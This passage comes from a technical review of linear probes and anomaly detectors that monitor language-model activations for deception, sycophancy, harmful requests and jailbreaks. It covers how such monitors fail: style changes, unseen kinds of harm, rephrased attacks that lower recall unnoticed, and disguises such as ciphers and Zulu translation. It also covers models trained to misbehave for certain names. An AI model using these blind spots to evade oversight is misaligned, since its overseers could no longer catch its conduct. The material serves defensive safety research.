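Even the transfer results may reflect the prompts more than deception. In 29% to 41% of the facts examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes detected these examples just as well as real lies, with AUROCs of at least 0.998 for both, so they seem to detect that the model has been told to deceive. The three datasets give that instruction in different ways, and a probe that learned one form of it may miss the others even if the model represents all deception alike.

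Kumar's other test keeps the kind of deception the same and changes only the style of the replies, such as to pirate talk, slang or sarcasm. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the score of a probe trained on plain replies fell from 0.993 to an average of 0.485 over eight styles. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data, and the score on the other four was 0.983.

Most of this apparent recovery from chance has nothing to do with the added styles. The second experiment used layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained only on plain replies already averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. The added styles contributed about 0.06. The 4-billion-parameter model's plain probe also scored differently in the two experiments, with 0.542 on robotic replies in one and 0.993 in the other.

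Layer choice could matter this much because plain data gives little basis for choosing between layers. In the 27-billion-parameter model, the confidence interval for the best layer runs from 14% to 98% of the model's depth. An engineer who expects changes of style should choose the layer using data that includes such changes.

### Persona directions

Researchers can also look for shared directions by building them from characters instead of examples of unsafe behaviour. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B answer the same ten questions as each of eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a cover-up operator, and each of seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker. The questions described situations such as handing over a project with embarrassing problems.

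The researchers averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. Averaging removes most of the variation within a character, so the leading components describe differences between characters. This resembles LDA with characters as classes, but without the correction for within-class spread. The first component separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones, and the model's default assistant persona fell near the honest group. To build a detector, the researchers projected replies from other datasets onto the first three components and trained a logistic regression on the resulting scores.

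They did the same for sycophancy, with characters such as a flatterer and a blunt adviser, and tested the probes on five datasets for each behaviour. In most cases where the training and test datasets differed, the three scores transferred better than the full activation. The largest gains came where the ordinary probe had transferred poorly, but performance on the training dataset itself sometimes fell. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Persona scores also improved transfer between the groups.

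These gains may not come from the characters alone, because a classifier with three inputs overfits less than one with thousands when the training set has only 84 to 599 examples. Mahadik and Skapars partly address this concern by including PCA on each dataset as a control. The sycophancy test sets have only 22 to 40 examples each, so each gain measured on them is imprecise. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the replication on an 8-billion-parameter model used that model's own answers to build the characters.

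The results don't yet show that a detector built this way can find an unanticipated behaviour. Combining all the characters into one set of directions helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy, but that set included characters for both behaviours, so neither was unseen. A stricter test would be to build the directions from deceptive characters only and use them to detect sycophancy.

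### Do unsafe behaviours share a direction?

A probe trained on one kind of unsafe behaviour may detect other kinds poorly for either of two reasons. The behaviours may share a direction that the probe fails to isolate because it also learns features specific to its training dataset. Alternatively, the behaviours may have no direction in common.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers evidence both for directions shared across kinds of truth and for directions specific to one kind. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five kinds of truth, such as definitions, logic or facts about fictional worlds, transferred well to the other four. They scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer for the user's. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. But a single probe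 trained on all the kinds together did well on each. After removing the directions common to all kinds, the researchers still found others that each detected one kind and were close to chance on the rest.

A jointly trained probe can work by adding up unrelated directions, so its success is weaker evidence for a shared direction than it seems. Classes A and B are at right angles, yet the merged score x₁ + x₂ detects 79% of each. For k unrelated kinds at equal distances, a merged direction keeps 1/√k of each one's best separation. With seven kinds and a best separation of 6, the AUROC would still be 0.95. A probe that worked this way would detect no kinds of unsafe behaviour outside its training data.

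Leaving one kind out of the joint training distinguishes the two explanations. Suppose all kinds are equally far from safe data, and any two have the same whitened cosine ρ. A merged direction fitted to k of them has a cosine with a new kind of

ρ√k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The table converts this into recall for an unseen kind, with the same distance and 13% false-positive rate as before.

| Cosine between any two kinds | 1 kind in training | 4 kinds | 10 kinds | Unlimited |
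|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 0.25 | 29% | 39% | 45% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 59% | 69% | 71% | 73% |

Labelling more kinds of unsafe behaviour helps detect a new kind only if the kinds have something in common. If they do, each additional kind helps average out what is peculiar to the others, and recall on the new kind rises towards a limit. That limit is well below the 87% recall that labelled examples of the new kind would give.

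For truthfulness, there is some evidence that probes transfer better when trained on more datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* cites a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which accuracy dropped by about 25% when probes trained on a single dataset were tested on new ones, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well. Transfer to sycophantic lies also depends on the model's training. Probes for factual truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 after chat training. This suggests that the angle between the directions for two kinds of behaviour can change with the model's training.

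These results best fit partial sharing between kinds of behaviour. Related kinds, such as evasion and exaggeration, or definitions and logic, share a lot. More distant pairs, such as role-play lies and sandbagging, share a little, and some pairs point in opposing directions. The previous section described similarly mixed evidence on categories of harmful request. An engineer can reasonably expect a broadly trained detector to catch new variants of the behaviours in its training data, but shouldn't count on it to catch a new kind of behaviour.

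### Holding out one class at a time

No published study appears to have tested LDA itself by leaving one kind of unsafe behaviour out of training at a time. Mohammad and Bayazıt fit LDA to pooled harmful prompts and test it on other benchmarks, and *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* does much the same with its own "LDA" directions. Those tests use prompts from new sources, but the kinds of harm probably overlap with those in training. The closest comparison is in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, which tried LDA while choosing a probe for transfer between kinds of truth, but chose logistic regression for its main results.

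The transfer experiments with other probes have the opposite problem. A new kind of deception usually comes from a new dataset, with its own prompts, format and length. If the probe fails, the cause could be the new kind or the new dataset. A useful test would separate them, and it could start from prompts that already exist. Park and colleagues built 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of 11 categories, matched in topic and form. An engineer could use them as follows:

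1. Remove one category completely, including from the data used to choose the layer, the shrinkage and any principal components.
2. Fit LDA to the other ten categories, once with a single "unsafe" label and once with a label for each category.
3. Set the threshold on a large separate set of safe prompts, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 100 harmless prompts in one category are too few for this, since the threshold would depend on one or two of them.
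4. Measure how many of the removed category's harmful prompts the detector flags, and how many of their harmless partners.
5. Repeat for all 11 categories, and then with fewer categories in training.

The harmless prompts paired with the unsafe ones matter because a detector could achieve high recall by flagging every prompt about an unfamiliar topic. Comparing the detector with one trained on data that includes the removed category, and with a classifier that uses only word frequencies, would help to interpret the result. Testing the same categories with prompts from another source would separately measure the effect of the dataset.

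In the two-population example, recall in this test would be no higher than the false-positive rate, whether A or B was left out. If real categories behaved like that, training on more labelled kinds of unsafe behaviour would not help a detector catch a new kind. The engineer would need a method that models normal activity and flags departures from it.

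## Can unknown kinds be caught as departures from normal activity?

Anomaly detection, which flags departures from safe activity, can catch some kinds of unsafe behaviour that nobody has labelled, because it needs only safe examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared several such detectors on five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The best one caught 62% of unsafe inputs on average at a 5% false-positive rate, while a probe trained on labelled examples caught 94%. On harmless inputs from unfamiliar sources, false-positive rates ranged from 12% to 92%.

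### Distance from the safe data

The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. If safe activations have mean m and covariance Σ, the squared distance of an activation x is

D²(x) = (x − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)

This is the squared distance from the safe mean after whitening, so a step in a direction where safe activations hardly vary counts for more than an equal step where they vary a lot. Because the formula needs the inverse of Σ, scarce examples cause the same problem as in linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and the same remedies apply. But safe examples are usually easier to collect than unsafe ones.

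In the two-population example, the squared distance is x₁²/9 + x₂². For safe requests it follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, so a threshold of 5.99 flags 5% of them. Class B, the requests about poisons, averages (6, −1), which has a squared distance of 36/9 + 1 = 5. Individual requests vary around that average, and 50% of class B exceeds the threshold. An LDA detector fitted to class A flags only 5% of class B at the same false-positive rate, because its direction is at right angles to class B's direction.

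Anomaly detection catches less of a known class than a method trained on labelled examples of it. Class A is as far from the safe average as class B, so the distance also catches 50% of class A, while LDA with labelled examples of A catches 72%. LDA catches more because its score is affected by safe variation along only one direction, whereas the distance is affected by safe variation in every direction.

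### How extra dimensions hide an unknown class

Suppose we add 4,094 useless numbers, each with a variance of 1, to the example to match the width of a real activation. The squared distance is now a sum of 4,096 terms, and for safe requests it averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. Class B's displacement still adds only 5 on average, which is small compared with that variation. The threshold for a 5% false-positive rate is about 4,246, and only 5.6% of class B exceeds it.

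The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of dimensions, assuming that the engineer knows the safe mean and covariance exactly and that the dimensions kept contain all of class B's displacement.

| Dimensions kept | Class B flagged | Distance at which a class is flagged half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 27% | 3.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.3% | 8.7 |
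| 4,096 | 5.6% | 12.3 |

Keeping fewer dimensions makes the detector more sensitive to unknown classes that differ from safe data in those dimensions. However, it will flag any class that differs only in the discarded dimensions no more often than it flags safe requests.

The engineer has to choose which dimensions to keep without knowing where an unknown class will appear. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a hundred random directions keep on average only 2.4% of class B's squared displacement. The detector then flags 5.1% of class B, even less than with all 4,096 dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) on safe data is better informed, but it works only if unsafe behaviour shows up in the directions where safe activations vary most. The detector can catch a very distant class without a good choice of dimensions. At a distance of 12.3, it catches half of the class even with every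 dimension kept.

### WDiscOOD

An alternative to discarding dimensions is to split them into two groups and measure a distance in each. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *WDiscOOD*, do this with LDA for image classifiers. Their aim is to recognise images that belong to none of the classes in the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Whiten the image features using the within-class covariance.
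2. Fit LDA to the known classes, with a ridge term for stability. The leading directions form the discriminant subspace.
3. Project the features onto everything at right angles to those directions. This is the residual subspace.
4. Measure the distance to the nearest class mean in the discriminant subspace and the distance to the overall mean in the residual subspace. Add them, with a weight α on the residual distance.

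If the known classes are safe requests and class A, the discriminant direction in whitened coordinates is (1, 2) and the residual direction is (2, −1). Class B coincides with the safe mean in the discriminant subspace, but its residual distance is 2.24, so the residual part can catch it. A class centred at (−1, −2) would have no residual displacement, but the discriminant part can catch it because it lies on the opposite side of the safe mean from class A. In general, the discriminant part catches inputs that fit none of the known classes along the directions that separate those classes, while the residual part catches inputs that lack something all known classes share.

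Chen, Lin and colleagues treated the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, as known, and tested the method on six collections of other images. The discriminant part worked better on three, including scenes and species of plants and animals, and the residual part worked better on the rest, including textures. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.872 on one standard network and 0.944 on another, compared with 0.866 and 0.943 for plain Mahalanobis distance. Whitening mattered more, since the first network's score was 0.812 without it.

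WDiscOOD's small gain over Mahalanobis distance makes sense because Mahalanobis distance already uses both the discriminant and residual parts. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance to a class mean is the sum of the squares of these two parts. WDiscOOD mainly lets the engineer change their relative weight.

Nobody appears to have published a test of WDiscOOD on language model activations, and it could be less effective there because safety datasets may have too few classes. With 1,000 classes, LDA used about half of the first network's 2,048 dimensions. For activations with 4,096 dimensions, a safety dataset with 14 kinds of harm and one safe class would give only 14 discriminant dimensions. The other 4,082 would fall in the residual subspace, where an unknown class could be hard to distinguish from irrelevant variation.

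### Models trained to misbehave for certain names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether anomaly detection can reveal a change in how a language model reaches its answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about subjects such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of a text. Each prompt contained a name, and the models learned to answer correctly for 16 of the names and to use a faulty shortcut for another 16.

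The researchers fitted the detectors to easy questions with four of the trustworthy names, then tested them on hard questions with 12 new names of each type. A good detector would flag the shortcut but not the harder questions or new names.

Averaged over the tasks, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an activation is with how isolated its neighbours are, scored slightly higher, at 0.846 and 0.762. Scores differed widely between tasks. The table gives the mean AUROC over all the detectors for four of them.

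| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Some of the results on Llama are poor because the model never learned the shortcut, so there was nothing to detect. This doesn't explain the poor results on sentiment and city populations, where it did learn the shortcut. The population results are harder to interpret because the correct answers also changed from almost always "true" on easy questions to "false" on hard ones.

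Changing the detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. Detectors that measured how parts of the network influenced the answer were less correlated, at 0.60, but combining them with activations didn't improve the results.

Johnston and colleagues also examined how detection performance related to the separation between the two groups, measured as the squared distance between the groups' average activations divided by the total variance. No detector worked well when this ratio was below 0.01. The ratio for safe requests and class B in the 4,096-dimensional example is 0.009, so these results are consistent with the dimension problem.

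It is less clear what the successful detectors responded to. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.828 on questions where the shortcut gives the correct answer and 0.790 where it gives a wrong one. The detector may therefore respond to the shortcut whether or not the answer is correct, but it could also respond to something about the names. Detection was easier on most tasks in an earlier version of the data, which had only one name of each type, and the researchers suspect that the names were the reason.

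### One angle from 200 safe prompts

LatentBiopsy takes dimensionality reduction to its limit by keeping a single number. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent*, runs PCA on the last-token activations of 200 safe Alpaca prompts and keeps the first component, c. For a new prompt with activation x, the detector computes the angle

θ = arccos(xᵀc / ‖x‖)

It then measures how far θ is from the average safe angle, in standard deviations, and flags large deviations in either direction.

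Angles both above and below the normal range need to be flagged because harmful prompts can shift the angle in either direction, depending on the model. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, the average angle was 1.18 radians for safe prompts and 1.80 for harmful ones. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it was 1.76 for safe prompts and 1.32 for harmful ones. Flagging only larger angles would have missed almost all the harmful prompts in the second model.

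The detector separated harmful AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts with an AUROC of 0.937 to 0.964 across six variants of these two small models. Using angles to several components lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, which fits the dimension trade-off. The detector also perfectly separated AdvBench prompts from XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound harmful.

These scores probably overstate how well LatentBiopsy would detect unknown harms. The harmful prompts' angles had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.05 radians, against about 0.2 to 0.3 for safe prompts. Llorente-Saguer suggests that this is because AdvBench prompts share a narrow template. Differences in final punctuation between AdvBench and Alpaca prompts could also contribute, because LatentBiopsy uses the last token and the paper mentions no step that removes punctuation. Llorente-Saguer also chose the layer using the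 evaluation data, although the choice changed AUROC by less than 0.08.

The detector is also fragile at strict thresholds because the harmful prompts are grouped so tightly. The paper's precision figures imply that catching 90% of harmful prompts means flagging 7% to 13% of Alpaca prompts. All harmful prompts get nearly the same score, and roughly 5% of safe prompts score higher, so a threshold that flags only 1% of safe prompts would probably miss almost all the harmful ones.

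### Typical neighbours

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies anomaly detection to the text itself, using three separate embedding models that turn a text into a vector. Its detector, T3, doesn't need the guarded model's activations, so it can protect models whose internals are inaccessible. Its safe data is about 40,000 texts from Alpaca and two similar collections.

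T3 reduces each text to 12 numbers, four from each of three embedding models. It draws a ball around each safe text, just large enough to reach that text's k-th nearest safe neighbour. Two of each model's four numbers record whether the new text lies inside any of these balls and how many contain it. T3 also draws a ball around the new text, reaching its k-th nearest neighbour among the texts under test. The other two numbers record whether this ball contains any safe texts and what share of them it contains. A model fitted to the 12 numbers from safe texts then scores how unusual the new text is. A text's score can therefore depend on which other texts the operator tests with it.

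On six collections of toxic or hateful text, one version of T3 had AUROCs of 0.963 to 0.994. Of six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks, T3 beat all the other detectors on only two, AdvBench and JailbreakBench. On BeaverTails, its better version scored 0.728, compared with 0.853 for DuoGuard, a guard model trained on labelled data.

The toxicity results may partly reflect where the texts came from. The harmful texts come from each benchmark, but the safe ones come from held-out parts of T3's own safe collections. Several of the toxicity benchmarks consist of tweets, which look different from instructions to an assistant whether or not they are hateful. The same problem affects the claim that T3 works in more than 14 languages after training on English. Its AUROC was almost identical in every language on one benchmark. But a detector that flagged all German text would also separate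 toxic German from safe English, so a fair test would include safe German text too.

T3 performed worse when safe and harmful texts were similar. On XSTest, its two versions scored 0.68 and 0.58. On pairs of preferred and rejected assistant replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, T3 and every other method scored about 0.5. Ganguly and colleagues point out that the preferred replies in this dataset often contain profanity too, so the "safe" data includes much of what the detector should flag. However, T3 detected jailbreaks disguised as students' questions with an AUROC of 0.98.

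### Clusters of sparse features

Chen, Kur and colleagues return to the guarded model's activations and look for a better set of dimensions. They start with the features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, as in the reward-hacking monitor described earlier. For some of their models, the dictionary has 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active for a typical input.

Their simpler detector, FreqMask-KM, groups the safe examples into clusters with similar active entries. It keeps only the entries that are active most often in safe data, typically 1% to 2% of the dictionary. A new input's score is the sum of the absolute differences between its kept entries and the average for the nearest cluster. If that cluster averages (4, 0, 2) on three kept entries, an input with (3, 0, 2) scores 1 and one with (0, 5, 2) scores 9. A more elaborate version, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns which entries to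 keep for each cluster and flags inputs that it reconstructs badly.

The researchers used about 206,000 safe examples and tested on requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. The table shows their results averaged over the five larger models.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe trained on unsafe labels | 0.986 | 94% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.909 | 62% |
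| FreqMask-KM | 0.904 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture on activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.893 | 48% |
| One-class SVM | 0.858 | 44% |

(A Gaussian mixture models safe data as several overlapping clouds, and a one-class SVM draws a boundary around it.)

The paper describes the loss from not using unsafe labels as 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC, but recall falls by about 32 percentage points. However, the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kinds of harm as in the test, an advantage it wouldn't have on an unknown kind. Leaving one kind out of its training data would make the comparison fairer.

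These results give little support to the idea that sparse, local features are necessary. A Gaussian mixture on ordinary activations did almost as well as the best sparse detector. FreqMask-KM uses the same entries for every cluster. Choosing the most frequent entries separately for each cluster is closer to the idea of local features, but it lowered average AUROC from 0.904 to 0.790. Selecting entries helped FreqMask-KM on the two largest models, by 0.12 and 0.09, but made almost no difference on the other three.

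The detectors could also be scoring well partly by detecting refusals, because the activations come from the end of the model's own response and instruction-tuned models refuse many harmful requests. That would make the detectors less useful against an attack that succeeds.

### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

An anomaly detector can't distinguish a new kind of unsafe request from a new kind of harmless request that is equally far from normal. Suppose a group of users starts writing harmless requests in an old dialect, and these average (−6, 1) in the two-population example. They are exactly as far from the safe average as the requests about poisons, so the detector flags 50% of them too, and no threshold on the distance can separate the two groups.

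Chen, Kur and colleagues measured this problem with two harmless datasets missing from the safe data, one of everyday situations to complete and one of helpful conversations with an assistant. When they added these to the safe test examples, FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. In three of the six models it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rank harmless inputs as more suspicious than unsafe ones. T3 has a related weakness with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench, a benchmark of such prompts, its false-positive rate was 22% to 25% at 95% recall, compared with 15% for one version of Llama Guard.

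One proposed answer is to measure distance relative to a broad background:

relative score = D²(x) measured from safe data − D²(x) measured from background data

Variation common to both datasets cancels out. Suppose the background has the same mean as the safe requests in the 4,096-dimensional example, but has four times their variance on the first two numbers and the same variance on the rest. The 4,094 useless numbers then contribute nothing to the score, and the detector again flags 50% of class B instead of 5.6%. But it also flags 50% of the harmless requests in dialect. A relative distance can therefore solve the problem of irrelevant dimensions and still fail to distinguish unusual requests from unsafe ones.

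In 2022, researchers at Anthropic used a simplified relative Mahalanobis distance and found that detection was easier in larger models. They suggested that a company might be able to reject most harmful requests without any harmful training data. Later results have been less encouraging. In preliminary tests, Johnston and colleagues found that the simplified score did worse than plain Mahalanobis distance, and their detectors generally worked worse on Llama than on the less capable Mistral. In the tests by Ganguly and colleagues, a relative Mahalanobis distance on text embeddings scored 0.56 to 0.65 on toxicity and below 0.5 on all six collections of harmful requests and jailbreaks.

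Broader safe data addresses the objection more directly. If the engineer adds the requests in dialect as another safe group and measures distance to the nearest group's average, the detector stops flagging most of them and still catches about half of class B. But broader safe data can make an unsafe class harder to detect. Suppose the engineer adds harmless questions from toxicology students, whose average is (3, −0.5), halfway between the original safe requests and class B. At the same threshold, the share of class B flagged falls from 50% to about 15%.

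A small amount of labelled data can also help. Chen, Kur and colleagues rescaled the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data. This worked because unsafe inputs and unfamiliar harmless inputs mostly fell into different clusters. AUROC rose to at least 0.962 on every model, and the false-positive rate on the harmless datasets fell to at most 4.1%. But the labelled examples came from the same harms and two harmless datasets as the test, so these results don't show how the detector would handle a third harmless dataset or a kind of harm with no labelled examples.

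The remaining option is to examine flagged requests more closely instead of refusing them. Even then, false alarms are a problem when unsafe requests are rare. If 1 request in 1,000 belongs to class B and the two-dimensional detector has a 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would read about 100 harmless requests for each unsafe one they found.

An operator could reduce human review by first passing flagged requests to a larger classifier, as Anthropic did in its live trial. But a classifier trained on known harms might dismiss an unknown kind of harm that the anomaly detector had found, so people would still need to read a random sample of the requests the classifier dismissed. Any unsafe cases they confirm can become labelled examples for the next version of the detector.

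## How is the detector kept current when classes, inputs or models change?

How much of the detector needs refitting depends on what changed. If attacks become more frequent, engineers only need to move the threshold, whereas a model update can invalidate everything fitted to the old activations. Most repairs need little computation, but some need newly labelled examples.

### Five kinds of change

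| Change | What goes stale | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|
| A new unsafe class appears | The set of class means, which lacks one; also the shared covariance if the new class has a different spread | Label examples and add a mean |
| An existing class moves | That class's mean, and with it the direction and threshold | Re-estimate the mean from recent examples |
| Class frequencies change | The threshold | Move the threshold |
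| The policy redraws the line between safe and unsafe | The labels | Relabel, then recompute the affected means |
| The developer updates the model | Everything except the labels | Run the labelled prompts through the new model and refit |

Changes in class frequency are the easiest to handle. In the two-population example, the threshold on x₁ + 6x₂ that makes the fewest errors is 7.5 + 3 ln(safe share / unsafe share), so it falls by 6.9 if the ratio of class A to safe requests rises tenfold. An operator who chose the threshold for its false-positive rate can keep it, because recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common each class is. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, however, precision rises from 8% to 48% when unsafe requests go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

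Class frequencies matter more when one label covers several classes. The earlier detector whose unsafe examples were 90% class A caught 87% of A and 35% of B, or 82% of unsafe requests overall. If the proportions reverse and 90% of unsafe requests are B, overall recall falls to about 40%, even though neither class's activations have changed.

A policy change does not alter the model's activations. Suppose a hospital decides to allow the questions about poisons that make up class B. If B has its own label, the operator can stop using its score. If A and B share the label "unsafe", someone has to find the B examples, relabel them and refit the direction. If the hospital allows questions about antidotes but not about doses, the policy splits class B, so annotators have to reread its examples even if B has its own label.

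### A class that moves

Suppose attackers rephrase their requests and class A's average moves from (3, 2) to (3, 1). Its average score on x₁ + 6x₂ falls from 15 to 9. With the threshold still at 7.5, recall drops from 87% to 59%. Safe requests haven't changed, so the false-positive rate stays at 13%, and an operator who watches only that rate won't notice the drop in recall.

The total number of flags hardly changes either. Among 100,000 requests of which 100 are unsafe, the detector flags about 13,200 safe ones both before and after the move, while the number of attacks it catches falls from 87 to 59. Reviewers might notice that drop, but they couldn't tell it from a fall in the number of attacks. To measure missed attacks directly, they would have to read requests that the detector did not flag, and only about one in 2,100 of those would be an attack. Regularly running the detector on a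 set of recent attacks from testers and incident reports takes less work, but it covers only known attacks.

Refitting doesn't always recover the lost recall. The table compares three places class A could move to, keeping the false-positive rate at 13%.

| New average of class A | Recall, old detector | Recall after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 59% | 62% |
| (6, 1) | 75% | 87% |
| (6, −1) | 13% | 87% |

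In the first case, class A has moved closer to the safe requests, so even the best direction separates them less well. Refitting the detector would recover less than half of the lost recall. Recovering the rest would require more informative activations, for example from another layer, or a second check on borderline requests. In the other two cases, class A is as far from the safe requests as before but in a different direction, so refitting recovers all the lost recall.

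### Adding a class without the old data

LDA needs only class means and a shared covariance, and a program can update both one example at a time. Hayes and Kanan (2019), in *Lifelong Machine Learning with Deep Streaming Linear Discriminant Analysis*, used this to teach an image classifier new classes without storing old images. When an example z of class k arrives, the method updates the class mean mₖ and the class count cₖ:

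mₖ ← (cₖmₖ + z) / (cₖ + 1), then cₖ ← cₖ + 1

The covariance update uses the class mean from before this step. If t is the number of examples seen so far,

Σ ← (tΣ + Δ) / (t + 1), where Δ = t/(t + 1) × (z − mₖ)(z − mₖ)ᵀ

(The first example of a new class has no earlier mean to compare with, so its covariance update should be skipped.) The method then scores each class as

zᵀΛmₖ − ½mₖᵀΛmₖ, where Λ = [(1 − ε)Σ + εI]⁻¹ and ε = 0.0001

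and picks the class with the highest score. These are the scores of ordinary LDA with a little shrinkage and equal class frequencies.

To add class B to the two-population example, the engineer averages its labelled requests, which gives (6, −1), and divides by the variances. The resulting weights are (2/3, −1), one third of those in the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ from the three-class example. The weights for class A stay the same, so adding B doesn't change how the detector scores A. With 4,096 numbers per activation, each new class requires storing only 4,096 numbers and a count.

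This convenience depends on four assumptions:

- The new class has roughly the same covariance as the others.
- Someone supplies correct labels.
- The network that produces the activations stays fixed.
- Old examples are as relevant as new ones.

Adding a mean for a new class still requires data. In the earlier example with 4,094 useless numbers, 100 examples of the new class gave only 64% accuracy, even with all the variances known.

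Hayes and Kanan tested streaming LDA only on images. They trained a network on 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, froze all but its last layer, and fed in the classes in sequence. Averaged over the sequence, streaming LDA had 75% of the accuracy of a network trained on all the data at once. Retraining just the last layer on all the data gave 85% of that accuracy. Ordinary training of the last layer on the stream gave only 15%, because the network forgot earlier classes.

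Keeping the covariance fixed after the first 100 classes barely reduced accuracy. On a smaller video collection, where the initial covariance came from only two classes, updating it raised relative accuracy from 92% to 96%. A safety detector trained first on safe requests and one kind of harm also starts with only two classes, so its covariance should probably be updated too.

The fourth assumption fails when a class moves. If class A's mean comes from 1,000 old requests around (3, 2), then 100 new ones around (3, 1) shift it only to (3, 1.91). Giving each new example a fixed weight of 1% would move the mean 63% of the way to (3, 1) after 100 requests, but would also make it noisier.

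The update needs some labelled requests that the detector missed. If reviewers label only what the detector flags, they see only the class A requests that still score above 7.5. Those average about 13.4, while the class as a whole now averages 9, so a mean updated from them would miss most of the change.

### Class means in language models

Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, built a detector of harmful prompts from the same quantities. At each layer of a language model, their Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator (MLPM) stores the mean last-token activation of safe prompts, that of harmful prompts, and a shared covariance with a ridge-type correction. It compares a new prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the two means and combines the results from a learned selection of layers. (The printed formula gives the more distant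 class the higher probability, presumably because of a missing minus sign.)

In principle, an operator could add a threat category to MLPM by adding one mean per layer. The paper presents the method as easy to adapt to new threats but doesn't test adding a category this way, though it includes two related experiments.

The first measures how much data MLPM needs. The researchers fitted it to random samples from WildGuardMix and averaged its F1 scores, as percentages, over eight benchmarks.

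| Training examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.7 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 79.2 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 85.1 | 87.1 | 84.0 |
| 10,000 | 87.8 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 86.6 |

The scores for 100 examples are inflated because two of the eight benchmarks contain no harmless prompts, and in another more than 90% of the prompts are harmful. A detector that flagged every prompt would average about 71. The samples also mix many kinds of harm, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well 100 examples of one new kind would work.

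In the other experiment, MLPM sorted WildGuardMix prompts into one safe class and 14 kinds of harm. It chose the right class for 65% to 67% of prompts, depending on the model. Always answering "safe" would be right for the 56% of prompts in the standard test set that are harmless. The 15-class version was 81% to 85% accurate at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. Using a mean for each kind of harm is therefore feasible, but it doesn't yet identify the kind reliably.

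New training data can also make a detector worse on inputs it used to handle. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues added the training sets of Aegis and ToxicChat to WildGuardMix, Llama's F1 rose from 69.2 to 77.6 on ToxicChat, but fell from 99.6 to 95.6 on HarmBench and from 72.9 to 69.4 on OpenAI's moderation data. An engineer should therefore rerun all the old tests after each update, including those for classes that the new data doesn't cover.

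### Learning from flagged requests

Both methods above need someone to notice a new class and label it. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect new classes automatically. Their guard is a separate small model, GPT-2, trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. It flags a prompt as unfamiliar if its Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the two class means exceeds the 99th percentile of the training distances. Each flagged prompt triggers a LoRA update to the guard, which trains a few added parameters and freezes the rest.

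The researchers disguised unsafe prompts with ten jailbreak methods, including role-play templates, ciphers and translation into Zulu. The guard flagged about 95% of the 1,050 disguised prompts as unfamiliar. Its reported precision implies that it also flagged about 3.5% of the 954 ordinary prompts. The task was easier than detecting an unknown kind of harm, because the ordinary training prompts were all under 100 characters and many jailbreaks are long or encoded. The guard had also been trained on 17,176 other jailbreaks to treat such prompts as unfamiliar.

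For each jailbreak method, Yang and colleagues updated the guard on about 50 flagged prompts, one at a time, and measured how many of 50 other prompts it then blocked. The guard reached its best blocking rate after a median of 2 updates, compared with 4 for Llama Guard updated the same way. The number of updates ranged from 2 for simple templates to 38, and encoded or Zulu prompts needed many more than templates did.

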